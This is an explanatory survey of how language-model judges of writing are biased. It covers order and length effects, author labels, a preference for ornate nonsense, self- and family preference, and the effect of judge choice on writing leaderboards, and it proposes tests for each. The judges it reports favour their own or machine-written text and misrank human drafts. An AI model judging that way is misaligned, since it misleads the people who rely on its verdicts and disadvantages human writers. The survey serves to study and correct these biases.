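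A judge can pass the swap test and still disagree with people. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compares a judge with people on 30 pairs of creative texts. The judge gave the same verdict on creative quality in both orders 83% of the time, but it agreed with people about which text was better, or that the two were tied, only 40% of the time. Its kappa, weighted by the size of each disagreement, was 0.08. The same judge was less consistent about whether the texts had followed their instructions, at 77%, but it agreed with people much more, with a kappa of 0.54. These figures are rough because there were only 30 pairs.

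### Order effects in lists and single scores

A judge that ranks a whole list has more positions to favour or penalise. In a trial reported in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), two open models ranked sets of texts written at five levels of humour, shown in random order. Chance would put the first text last 20% of the time, but Llama 70B put it last 39% of the time and Qwen 72B 67%. The effect was weaker for persuasiveness, at 16% and 37%. Anyone who has a judge rank poems in batches, as Sawicki and colleagues did, needs to reshuffle each batch several times.

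Order can also affect a judge that scores one text at a time, because choosing from a list of described scores, such as 1 to 5, is like answering a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that six judges favoured certain places in the list of scores, some the first and others the last. The order of the criteria also mattered. Reordering the rubric changed which candidate came top on 15% to 41% of prompts. The remedy is to run the rubric in several orders, with each score appearing equally often in each place, and average the results.

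### Length

Length is harder to test than order because a longer piece may really be better. Zarei and colleagues had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and asked four judges to compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, which may reflect fuller coverage of the article rather than bias.

Comparing pieces of the same length is one way to separate the two explanations. Zarei and colleagues told each model to write a summary a tenth as long as its article, but first drafts came within 10% of the target only 7% to 60% of the time, depending on the model. So they used a program that counted the words and sent each summary back for rewriting until it fitted. Among the rewritten summaries, the longer one won 57% of decided pairs, 17 points less than before. Winners were about one word longer than losers on average, down from 13 or 14. This suggests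 that many of the earlier verdicts had depended on length, though rewriting a summary also changes what it says.

Cutting stories to a fixed length could ruin them, so for fiction it is better to select pairs that already match in length. Alternatively, the tester can split the pairs by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter story. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of the pairs in which people preferred the longer story and 50% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. As in the swap test, the average of the two figures, 65%, is the judge's balanced accuracy, and half the difference between them, 15 points, is the effect of length.

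When there are too few matched pairs, statistical control can use all of them. The tester fits an equation such as

log-odds that the judge picks A = b₀ + b₁ × (people's preference for A) + b₂ × (length of A − length of B)

The logistic function σ turns the log-odds into a probability. The coefficient b₂ measures how much extra length sways the judge between stories that people like equally. If b₀ is zero and b₂ is 0.4 per 100 words, a story 200 words longer than an equally popular rival has log-odds of 0.8 and wins 69% of the time. To correct a verdict, the tester sets the difference in length to zero and recalculates the probability.

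This correction can go too far. If only two or three people rated each story, their ratings measure preference poorly, and the equation will attribute some of the effect of quality to length. People may also prefer longer work. On ChangeMyView, extra length helped a reply slightly more with people than with models, so removing the models' preference for length would probably have made them agree with people less. The tester should fit the same kind of equation to people's choices, without the term for their preference, and compare its length coefficient with that of an equation for the judge's choices. Only the difference needs correcting.

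### Formatting

Headings, bold type and bullet points are easier to test than length, because a tester can remove them without changing a word. The judge compares the formatted and plain versions of the same text, in both orders. If ties aren't allowed, a judge with no formatting bias should pick each version about half the time.

Presentation sways people too. According to Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, James and Kjorstad found that economists think better of papers typeset in LaTeX, the software most mathematicians use. Whether formatting should count depends on the work. A poem's line breaks are part of the poem, and a bulleted list may help an advertisement sell, but bold type should not improve a short story's score.

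### Authorship labels

Readers rate a story lower when they believe a machine wrote it, and model judges can show the same bias more strongly. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) tested human and model judges with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. They took 30 of his versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write one in each of the same styles. The judges chose which of the two versions better matched the style. Some judges saw no author labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped labels.

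| Evaluators | Chose GPT-4's version, no labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55% | 48% | 62% |
| 13 models | 49% | 30% | 64% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 14 percentage points and the models' by 34. The first labels named Queneau, but his fame probably doesn't explain the models' bias, because they showed a similar bias when the labels were simply "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when one text was "written by an award-winning AI" and the other "written by a human". Haverals and Martin ran these tests on models available in the first half of 2025.

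*Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors* (Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora, 2026) reports a similar penalty with complete stories. Four small or older models judged three Italian fairy tales that ChatGPT had written in the style of Roald Dahl. Each model filled in a questionnaire about each tale 100 times under each of three authorship labels. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models rated a story's chance of winning a literary prize at an average of 3.09 when the label named a human author, 2.71 for a human working with AI and 2.35 for AI alone. The 3,600 questionnaires make these averages precise, but they cover only three stories.

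Newer models respond less uniformly to author labels. Popov, an economist at Cardiff University, asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to mark four of his own documents out of 10 for writing quality. He changed only the filename, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Sergey" or "Document_from_ChatGPT". An AI system's name, compared with a neutral or human one, lowered the average mark GPT gave by 0.09 points and Gemini's by 0.20, but raised Claude's by 0.12. In a second experiment, with 90 AI-written texts, all three judges gave marks 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under AI names than under human ones.

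Even effects this small could decide many close contests. Gemini's repeated scores for the same file mostly fell within half a point of their average. If those scores follow a bell curve, a 0.2-point penalty for an AI name means that a copy with the name would score below an identical copy without it about 70% of the time. Haverals and Martin had the models choose between two texts, which can make a slight preference look large in the same way.

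An average difference can also be small because larger effects cancel out. On Popov's sample exam answer, Gemini gave "Chen" 0.24 points more than "Sergey", but on an extract from his unfinished book it gave "Chen" 0.35 points less. The average difference across the four documents was 0.05. A label test therefore needs many different texts, because repeating it on a few only gives a more precise measure of the label's effect on those few.

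A label can change a judge's scores without naming an author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models scored sets of 20 story ingredients, such as events and characters, that they or other models had picked from a common list. Each set appeared once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The "your own selection" label raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, whichever model had made the selection. Because there was no prose to recognise, the label itself must have caused the difference. The experiment doesn't show whether judges favour machine-written prose when it has no label.

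The obvious remedy is to remove names from the text, filename and metadata. The test should also present the work to the judge in the same way the finished system will. In a small trial by Popov, adding Claude's name to a filename raised the mark Claude gave one document from 3.56 to 4.25 when the filename appeared in the prompt. When Claude opened the document as an uploaded file, the same change lowered the mark from 4.77 to 4.49.

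### Ornate nonsense

A judge may reward writing that merely sounds literary. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports that Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 for this tendency. He began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding technical jargon, references to the body and film noir atmosphere, and asked the models to rate their literary quality out of 10.

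The models consistently rated nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on. One phrase that scored well began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void". When Heilig added nonsense to an argument, it sometimes raised the models' verdicts and sometimes lowered them.

Heilig's study had not been peer-reviewed when The Star reported on it, and the report gives no average scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. The study tested only one company's models, and no one appears to have published a matching test of others. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved, accepts that such phrases can disrupt a model's judgment but doubts that people are very different. Some readers might admire the phrase about the void as experimental poetry. A tester would need to show the same passages to their intended readers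 to find out whether only the model has this fault.

A fuller test would separate ornament from meaning by using four versions of each passage. Suppose a judge gives these scores out of 10:

| | Makes sense | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain words | 6 | 2 |
| Ornate words | 8 | 7 |

The extra two points for ornate prose that makes sense could be a matter of taste. The effect of scrambling is a bigger problem. It lowers the plain passage's score by four points but the ornate one's by only one, so the ornate style is hiding the lack of meaning from the judge. A judge like this could pass a check that uses ruined copies of ordinary stories and still overrate a pretentious one. It would also be a poor source of reward for training another model.

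The test passages need to be new, because a judge that has learned to recognise well-known examples may still reward fresh nonsense of the same kind. Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025 and later noticed that GPT described some of his phrases as a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them.

A judge's own explanations cannot replace such tests. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) weakened the vocabulary, rhythm or voice of literary passages and checked how the scores of two reasoning models changed. The models' explanations did not always match their scoring.

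### A short checklist

- Collect about 200 pairs of the kind the judge will see, with human verdicts, including both close and clearly unequal pairs.
- Run each pair twice in the original order and once reversed. Record the balanced rate, the slot's gain and the flip rate. With 200 pairs and a flip rate of 30%, the margin of error on the slot's gain is at most about four points.
- Treat pairs with contradictory verdicts as ties, or have a person decide them.
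- Compare the judge's accuracy when people preferred the longer piece with its accuracy when they preferred the shorter one.
- Strip the formatting from a sample of texts and check whether the plain versions lose to the formatted ones.
- Hide all names. If the finished system can't hide them, swap them on at least 50 different texts and measure the change.
- Slip in a few newly written passages of ornate nonsense. If any of them beats a competent plain passage, have a person read whatever the judge ranks highest.
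- Repeat the tests whenever the model, the prompt or the way of delivering the text changes.

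## Testing whether a judge favours machine-written text

A tester can swap the order of two stories or rename a file without changing the text. Authorship is harder to test, because a different author means a different text. When a judge picks a model's story over a person's, the model's story may be better.

### Three kinds of preference

A judge that unfairly picks a machine-written story may be showing any of three preferences. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own outputs. Family preference is a tendency to overrate the outputs of related models from the same developer. A judge may also favour machine-written text regardless of which model wrote it.

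Self-preference and family preference distort comparisons between AI systems, so they matter to a company choosing between two chatbots. A general preference for machine text matters more to the organiser of a story competition, because it disadvantages human entrants.

Researchers test for this bias by comparing judges with people and with one another. Suppose a GPT model picks GPT's stories over people's 75% of the time. If readers do so 60% of the time, quality may account for 10 of the 25 points above an even split, leaving 15 to explain. If models from other companies also pick GPT's stories 75% of the time, none of those 15 points is self-preference. Researchers also use tasks with checkable answers, where a judge's mistakes are easy to identify.

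### People's choices as the baseline

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025, *PNAS*) compared models' choices with people's. The researchers collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same five models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend, based on one human and one machine description shown in both orders. People did the same task with the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without knowing who had written each description.

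| Description of | Machine writer | People chose the machine's version | Models chose the machine's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products, but there is none for GPT-3.5's film summaries. People also liked GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so their quality may explain much of the models' preference for them.

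The human baseline is weak because it comes from 13 research assistants, six for each kind of text. A different group might have made different choices, just as trained writers and general readers differed from each other in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues.

A gap between models' and people's preferences also doesn't show what caused it. The models wrote the product descriptions from a list of features, so their versions may have stated the features more plainly. A judge could prefer them for that reason without favouring machine-written text in general. The gap doesn't appear in every study either. When Haverals and Martin hid who wrote each version in their stylistic exercises, 13 models chose GPT-4's versions slightly less often than people did.

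### Crossing judges with writers

The five models in the *PNAS* study were both the writers and the judges, and every judge assessed every writer. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used this to look for self-preference with the equation

share choosing the machine's text = average + writer's effect + judge's effect + γ

The writer's effect is how strongly judges in general favour a model's text, and the judge's effect is how strongly a judge favours machine text in general. The last term, γ, applies only when the judge and the writer are the same model. When all 25 combinations of judge and writer are present, γ is the average of the five results in which a model judges its own text minus the average of the other 20.

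For products, judges chose their own model's text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time, so γ was 1.3 percentage points. It was −1.0 for papers, 5.4 for films and 1.9 across all three, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. In 4 of 15 cases, the judge that most favoured a model's text was that same model, compared with 3 expected by chance. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a self-preference of 3.4 points, so a large one is unlikely, but a small one could have gone undetected.

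Position bias can be mistaken for such an effect or hide one. Averaged over both orders, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 19.5 points less often than other models' descriptions. But it decided 72% of the pairs containing its own text by position, compared with 26% of the others, and averaging pulls the rate for pairs decided this way towards 50%. On pairs where it gave the same verdict in both orders, it chose its own text 1.9 points more often.

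*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour their own model family by having them assess answers from both their own and other families. It used two sizes of model from each of four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), and no judge saw its own answers. The 194 prompts were general chatbot requests, so the results bear only indirectly on creative work.

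Awuni and colleagues measured family preference by comparing the wins that Qwen's answers got from a Qwen judge with the wins the same answers got from other judges. Checking only whether the Qwen judge gives Qwen's answers more wins than other families' answers wouldn't show family preference, because Qwen's answers may be better. The second and third columns of this table are calculated from their reported figures, counting a tie as half a win.

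| Family | Wins for its answers from its own judge | Wins for other families' answers from that judge | Wins for its answers from other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

The obvious method shows a 16-point bias for Qwen and none for Yi, but the better method shows that each favours its own family by 7.6 points. The obvious method missed the Yi judge's preference for Yi's answers because those answers were weak. Across the four families, the preference averaged 6.7 points and ranged from 3.4 to 8.4. It did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues accounted for which answers two human raters preferred, although the raters agreed with each other on only two thirds of items.

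That average is above the entire interval Żatuchin found for self-preference. The most likely reason is that Awuni and colleagues' judges chose between two machine-written texts, while judges in the *PNAS* study always chose between a human-written text and a machine-written one. In that second kind of choice, a shared preference for machine text may outweigh smaller preferences for particular models.

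Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 models' answers to 100 questions, such as how to clean a showerhead, and kept pairs of answers with nearly equal scores. They then measured how often each model chose its own answer, and subtracted a baseline from pairs that did not include its own answer. Stronger models were often no fairer than weaker ones, and some were less fair.

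But two answers counted as "equal" if their scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10, while the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer. In many of these pairs, one answer may therefore have been better, and the judge could have been right to prefer it.

### Tasks with right answers

Checkable tasks remove the argument about quality. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used instructions that a program can verify, such as "no commas", and computer code with a set of tests. Twelve judges decided whether each answer met each requirement. For every judge, Pombal and colleagues calculated

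self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that it passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A judge that wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. On the simple instructions, the ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two judges were clearly above 1. On code, GPT-5's ratio was 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct. A very accurate judge makes so few mistakes that a modest number of them on its own work can produce a very large ratio.

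The result on code could come from misunderstanding rather than favouritism. A model that misunderstands a problem will write code that fails, then pass it for the same reason. Instructions like "no commas" leave little to misunderstand, which may be why the ratios there were close to 1. Żatuchin makes a similar point about a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models strongly preferred background passages they had written themselves. Those passages repeated what the model already treated as true, so the experiment could not separate a preference for its own text from agreement with the content.

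Pombal and colleagues also tested medical advice, where some requirements, such as tone, are matters of judgement. Judges showed more self-preference on requirements about communication than on those about accuracy. GPT-5 was 1.54 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of an unrelated model, but for Llama 4 Maverick the ratio was only 0.71. The correct verdicts in this test came from a majority vote of five models, which is less reliable than checking with a program. Self-preference evidently varies between judges and tasks, and none of these tasks shows how large it is for stories or advertisements.

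### When experts disagree with the judge, and when they agree

Two studies of scholarly writing compared a judge with human experts and had opposite outcomes.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, recruited 105 researchers to compare drafts of literature reviews, which survey the published work on a topic. The researchers judged topics in their own areas without knowing who had written the drafts. AI systems won only 208 of 904 decided matches against human drafts, or 23%. Zhao and colleagues then gave 500 comparisons to Qwen3 235B, an open model from 2025. Their ratings for overall usefulness give these rankings:

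| Writer | Experts' rank | Qwen's rank |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 5 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 8 | 7 |
| GLM 4.6 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 |

Without the human drafts, the judge's ranking is nearly identical to the experts', with a Spearman correlation of 0.97. The only difference is that the judge places each of the two Qwen systems above a neighbour that the experts ranked higher. A small family preference would produce this, but the neighbours were close enough that it could be chance. The human drafts move much further, from first in the experts' ranking to eighth in the judge's. A judge can evidently rank AI systems much as experts do and still badly misrank human writing.

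Comparing Qwen's judgements with a second model's would not have exposed the failure. Qwen agreed with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 75% of comparisons for overall usefulness, but with the experts on 61%. The experts agreed with one another on 86%. Some of Qwen's errors may have come from missing information, because it worked from a short prompt while the experts could look up the cited papers.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.81 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.47 for Qwen. (The ratings in the table imply 0.64 for Qwen, so the reported figure may come from a different sample.) But these correlations do not reveal where GPT-5.4 and Claude placed the human drafts. Suppose a judge ranks the nine AI systems perfectly and puts people sixth. The human drafts move five places and five AI systems each move one, so

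Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (5² + 5 × 1²) / (10 × 99) = 0.82

A correlation that sounds respectable can thus hide a serious error about the one writer who isn't a machine.

The second study, King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), used 134 human peer reviews of 124 draft papers. The reviews came from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help authors before the authors submit to a journal. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5 compared the reviews. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, explains that a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it whether it appeared first or second.

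In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026), GPT-5.5 chose the AI review over the human one every time. Three former journal editors all read the same ten pairs, without knowing that one review in each pair came from a machine, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. A majority takes two of the three votes, so the four votes for human reviews could have decided at most two pairs, and most editors preferred the AI review in at least eight. If a coin toss decided each pair, the AI review would win eight or more about 5% of the time.

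The agreement between GPT-5.5 and the editors doesn't show that GPT-5.5 can tell a good review from a bad one. A rule that always picks the machine's text would have matched the editors' choices 87% of the time, and the experts' choices on literature reviews 23% of the time. GPT-5.5 behaved exactly like that rule. To distinguish an ability to judge quality from a preference for machine text, a tester needs pairs in which people clearly preferred the human text.

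King and Worthington ran checks that make it unlikely that the AI reviews won on style alone. Turner reports that the AI reviews still led when the human reviews were rewritten in AI style, and when only reviews of similar length were compared. The AI reviews also made about a third as many incorrect claims about the papers. Dolan adds that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs when it could read the full manuscript.

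The evidence from human judges is weaker. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would, so they could not assess a review's scientific depth. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects, and that a language model generated the criteria for comparing reviews.

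Other groups of readers have given mixed verdicts. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and organisers at AAAI-26, an AI conference that added a labelled AI review to every paper. Respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but Li notes that they named weak judgement of the big picture as one of the AI's main faults. Li also cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness.

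Machines may have done much better at peer reviews than at literature reviews because a peer review can succeed by finding many specific errors, while a literature review has to organise a whole field. But the two studies also used different models and different kinds of human judge.

### Familiar wording

Researchers have proposed three main causes for these preferences. A judge may favour text that is predictable to it, text that it recognises as its own, or text in a style that it shares with other models.

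Predictability has the most direct evidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. The less probable the piece that actually comes next, the greater the model's surprise. Perplexity summarises this for a whole text:

perplexity = e^(average surprise), where surprise = −ln(probability of the piece that came next)

In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, the judge's average surprise was 0.69 for answers from its own model family and 1.38 for other answers. Those figures correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4, as if the judge were choosing between two equally likely continuations at each step instead of four.

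They then added this difference in predictability to a statistical model of the judges' choices. The coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. In an otherwise even contest, that would lower the chance of winning from 57% to 53%. Predictability may therefore explain much of family preference, but the analysis can't prove it, because related models also share vocabulary, formatting and opinions, and text that shares these is easier to predict.

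*Is the Judge Its Twin?* tests the idea on very short stories. It follows two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through assistant training. If this training teaches a model to write predictably, it might also teach the model to reward predictable writing.

Training changed the models' writing much more than their judging. As measured by a model from the other family, stories by trained OLMo-2 models were 7–9% less surprising than stories by the raw model, and for Zephyr the drop was about 25%. But when the models judged which story was better, training raised no judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point. Because there were only ten story prompts, the true increase could have been as much as about five points on the pairs that differed most.

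The final OLMo-2 model favoured predictable stories more than any other judge did, but only slightly. Based on its estimated slope, predictability alone would lead it to choose a trained Zephyr model's story over an equally long raw-model story about 54% of the time. This effect is too small to produce a gap like the one for product descriptions, where models chose GPT-4's text 53 percentage points more often than people did.

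The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Awuni and colleagues measured how familiar a text was to the judge itself, including familiarity with the habits of related models. In the story experiment, judges read only stories from the other model family, and a raw model measured how predictable those stories were. That experiment's result is evidence against a growing preference for predictable stories in general, but only weak evidence on whether a judge favours stories that resemble its own. Both of its judges had 7 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

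### Recognising its own work

The evidence that judges recognise their own writing is mixed. Żatuchin cites work by Panickssery and colleagues that linked self-preference to self-recognition in three models, and later tests in which ten models showed no consistent ability to recognise their own text. Pombal and colleagues did find a link between recognition and self-preference. They also found much stronger self-preference when a judge compared two answers than when it checked one against a list, possibly because its own answer is easier to spot beside another.

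Recognising machine text cannot explain a preference for it that all models share. If anything, recognition might lower scores, since judges tend to mark down text labelled as machine-written. A judge that preferred machine prose when it was unlabelled but penalised the label would be responding to features of the prose, whether or not it could identify the source.

### A shared style

A style shared by different models fits the results on human and machine text better. Every judge in the *PNAS* study, including those from three other developers, chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. Tutone and colleagues' judge gave a run of perfect scores to stories by five different models, which fits the same pattern.

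Żatuchin also describes an experiment in which rewriting both answers in the same style cut self-preference by a third to a half. Style therefore seems to explain part of the preference, and the rest could come from content or from habits that survive rewriting. Awuni and colleagues found that overall similarity between texts did not predict family preference, but their measure mostly captures meaning and broad style and could miss surface habits such as lists and hedging.

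### Judges from other families and mixed panels

When comparing AI systems, using a judge from a different developer avoids self-preference and should remove most family preference. It does little when comparing human writing with machine writing. In the *PNAS* study, none of the five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions at a rate close to the 36% recorded for people.

A panel of judges from several families has the same limitation. Suppose every judge gives machine text an unearned 10 points and gives its own family's text 7 more. A panel with one judge from each of four families gives those families an average bonus of

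10 + 7/4 = 11.75 points

All four families receive the same bonus, so the panel compares them fairly with one another. A fifth family with no judge on the panel gets a bonus of only 10 points, and a human writer gets none. Adding judges from more families cannot remove the 10 points that all the judges give to machine-written text.

Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families reduced but did not eliminate self-preference on simple instructions, while accuracy stayed the same or improved. Including accurate judges mattered more than including many families. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of a panel altered 18.5% of verdicts compared with a panel balanced across families. Anyone who uses a panel should therefore fix its members before seeing any results.

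Different models also agree too often for a panel of them to count as several independent opinions. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports this for AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. When all the models on a panel share the same preferences, a unanimous verdict is only weak evidence that the verdict is right.

### Rewriting, separate criteria and examples

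Rewriting the human and machine texts in one style can show how much style affects a judge's verdict. If a judge picks machine-written business plans 90% of the time before the rewrite and only 60% after it, style probably accounted for much of its preference. People should check a sample of the rewritten texts, because a rewrite can also add or lose an argument. The method suits ideas and reviews, where the content matters most. It makes little sense for a poem or a story, because the rewrite would replace the qualities the judge is supposed to assess.

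Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on separate criteria instead of giving one overall verdict, which reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. This only requires changing the prompt, but it may help less with fiction, where judges often give nearly the same score on every criterion.

Showing a judge some expert verdicts had a larger effect in the literature-review study. Zhao and colleagues selected examples on similar topics or with a similar structure, and added research gaps that human authors had identified. The correlation with the experts' ranking rose to 0.79 for Qwen, 0.95 for GPT-5.4 and 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the experts ranked the human drafts first, GPT-5.4 must have placed them in the top three and Claude in the top two to reach these correlations. Randomly chosen examples helped Qwen less, raising its correlation to 0.63.

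The examples may have worked partly by teaching the judges to spot human drafts, which usually won. Testing the judges on pairs in which experts preferred the machine's draft would show whether they had learned only to pick the human one.

Any judge that will compare human and machine writing needs separate accuracy figures for pairs in which readers preferred the machine's text and pairs in which they preferred the person's, as in the test for length. For example, a judge might agree with readers on 95% of the pairs in which they preferred the machine's story but only 45% of those in which they preferred the person's. If most of the test pairs favoured the machine, the judge's overall accuracy could be close to 95%, which would hide the problem. A competition that cannot collect enough pairs of both kinds should judge human and machine entries separately, or have people choose between them.

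## Using a judge to score and rank systems

A writing leaderboard ranks AI systems using thousands of a judge's verdicts on their texts. If the judge favors ornate prose or text from its own model family, many of those verdicts are biased in the same direction. Collecting more verdicts then makes the ranking look more precise without making it more accurate.

### Three writing leaderboards

EQ-Bench Creative Writing uses one of Anthropic's Claude models as its judge. Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI* identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, and describes two scores. For the rubric score, the judge reads each story alone and marks it against a list of qualities, but the best models get similar scores. The main ranking uses an Elo score, a type of rating first used in chess, based on the judge's comparisons of stories by two models.

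On its sister leaderboard for emotional intelligence, EQ-Bench calculates Elo scores with the Bradley–Terry method. On the usual Elo scale, if one system leads another by d points, then

chance that the leader wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On the Elo scale, a 100-point lead means the judge is expected to prefer the leading system in 64% of comparisons. Suppose readers prefer system A's stories to system B's 64% of the time, and the judge agrees with readers on 73% of pairs, whichever system they prefer. The judge then picks A only 56% of the time, which shrinks A's lead from 100 points to about 45. A judge biased toward A's style would widen the lead instead. A confidence interval calculated only from the judge's verdicts accounts for neither error.

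*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues) has 1,000 writing tasks in English and Chinese. Most are practical; 183 are in literature and the arts, and 128 are in advertising and marketing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote five criteria for each task, and people reviewed them. The judge scores each text from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the text's overall score is the average. To make scoring cheaper, Wu and colleagues trained a small "critic" model on about 155,000 of Claude's scores.

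Hemingway-bench uses human judges. Surge AI had professional screenwriters, poets, copyeditors and other experienced writers compare responses by two models without knowing which models wrote them. They made over 5,000 comparisons, covering everyday requests such as bedtime stories and harder ones such as imitating 1950s Beat poetry. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the top three places.

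Surge sells human ratings to AI developers, so it gains if they distrust automatic judges. Most of the WritingBench team works at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models that WritingBench ranks and the one its critic is built on. EQ-Bench has the least obvious commercial interest, since it began as one researcher's project (Paech, 2023). But it doesn't correct for self-preference, as Wombatech notes, and that could help Claude models.

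The same concern applies to WritingBench. Claude 3.7 wrote the criteria and supplied the scores used to train the critic. Two versions of Claude 3.7 lead the paper's table with 7.91 and 7.85, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 with 7.70. Self-preference could explain this, but Claude may also simply write well, since Surge's writers ranked a later Claude model highly.

### Do the rankings agree?

No one appears to have published a comparison of all three rankings. The closest evidence is Surge's finding that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", which is worse than guessing. The phrase "as little as" suggests that Surge chose the lowest of several figures. Surge doesn't say how many comparisons the figure covers or how often its writers agreed with one another. Surge says the judge was Claude 3.7, so the result may not hold for a newer one.

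One of Surge's examples shows how a judge can go wrong. The prompt asked for a short story about moving from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. Several writers unanimously preferred Gemini 3 Flash's story to a story by the model then ranked second on EQ-Bench. One writer counted four metaphors in the losing story's first five sentences.

EQ-Bench's judge preferred the overwritten story on seven of nine criteria. It marks the strength of each preference with plus signs, and it gave that story 28 and Gemini's 3. All three of Gemini's were for avoiding verbosity and "poetic overload", so the judge had detected the fault, but the other criteria outweighed it. Surge chose this example to support its argument, though the result resembles Heilig's results with ornate nonsense.

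Leaderboards often cite their correlation with another ranking as evidence that they work. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes a 2024 test in which judges scored creative writing by 19 models. One measure was how well a judge's scores correlated with Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on general chatbot answers. LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3* reports a 98.6% correlation with human rankings for Arena-Hard-Auto, another model-judged benchmark.

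These correlations are weak evidence about writing, because a model that is better at one task tends to be better at most others. Paech found that scores on the original EQ-Bench, a test of understanding emotions, correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. A judge that measured only general ability would rank a wide range of models quite well but would not help choose between the top two.

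A ranking can also change with the judge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report in *UDA* that judges' preferences lead to inconsistent rankings, and EQ-Bench told users of an earlier version not to compare results from different judges directly. According to the project's code page (X-PLUG, *WritingBench*, 2025), the WritingBench team switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its judge and revised its tasks in April 2025. Between the first and final versions of the WritingBench paper, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 8.55 to 7.70 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 6.35 to 4.42. The two sets of scores are not on the same scale, so these drops don't show that either model got worse.

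### What rubrics and reference texts add

The first version of the *WritingBench* paper (2025) tested how much the choice of criteria affects a judge's agreement with human annotators. Five annotators with training in linguistics compared two responses to each of 300 tasks and could call a tie. Two judges assessed the same responses using three kinds of criteria. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the annotators.

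| Criteria given to the judge | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| One list for every task, by experts | 69% | 65% |
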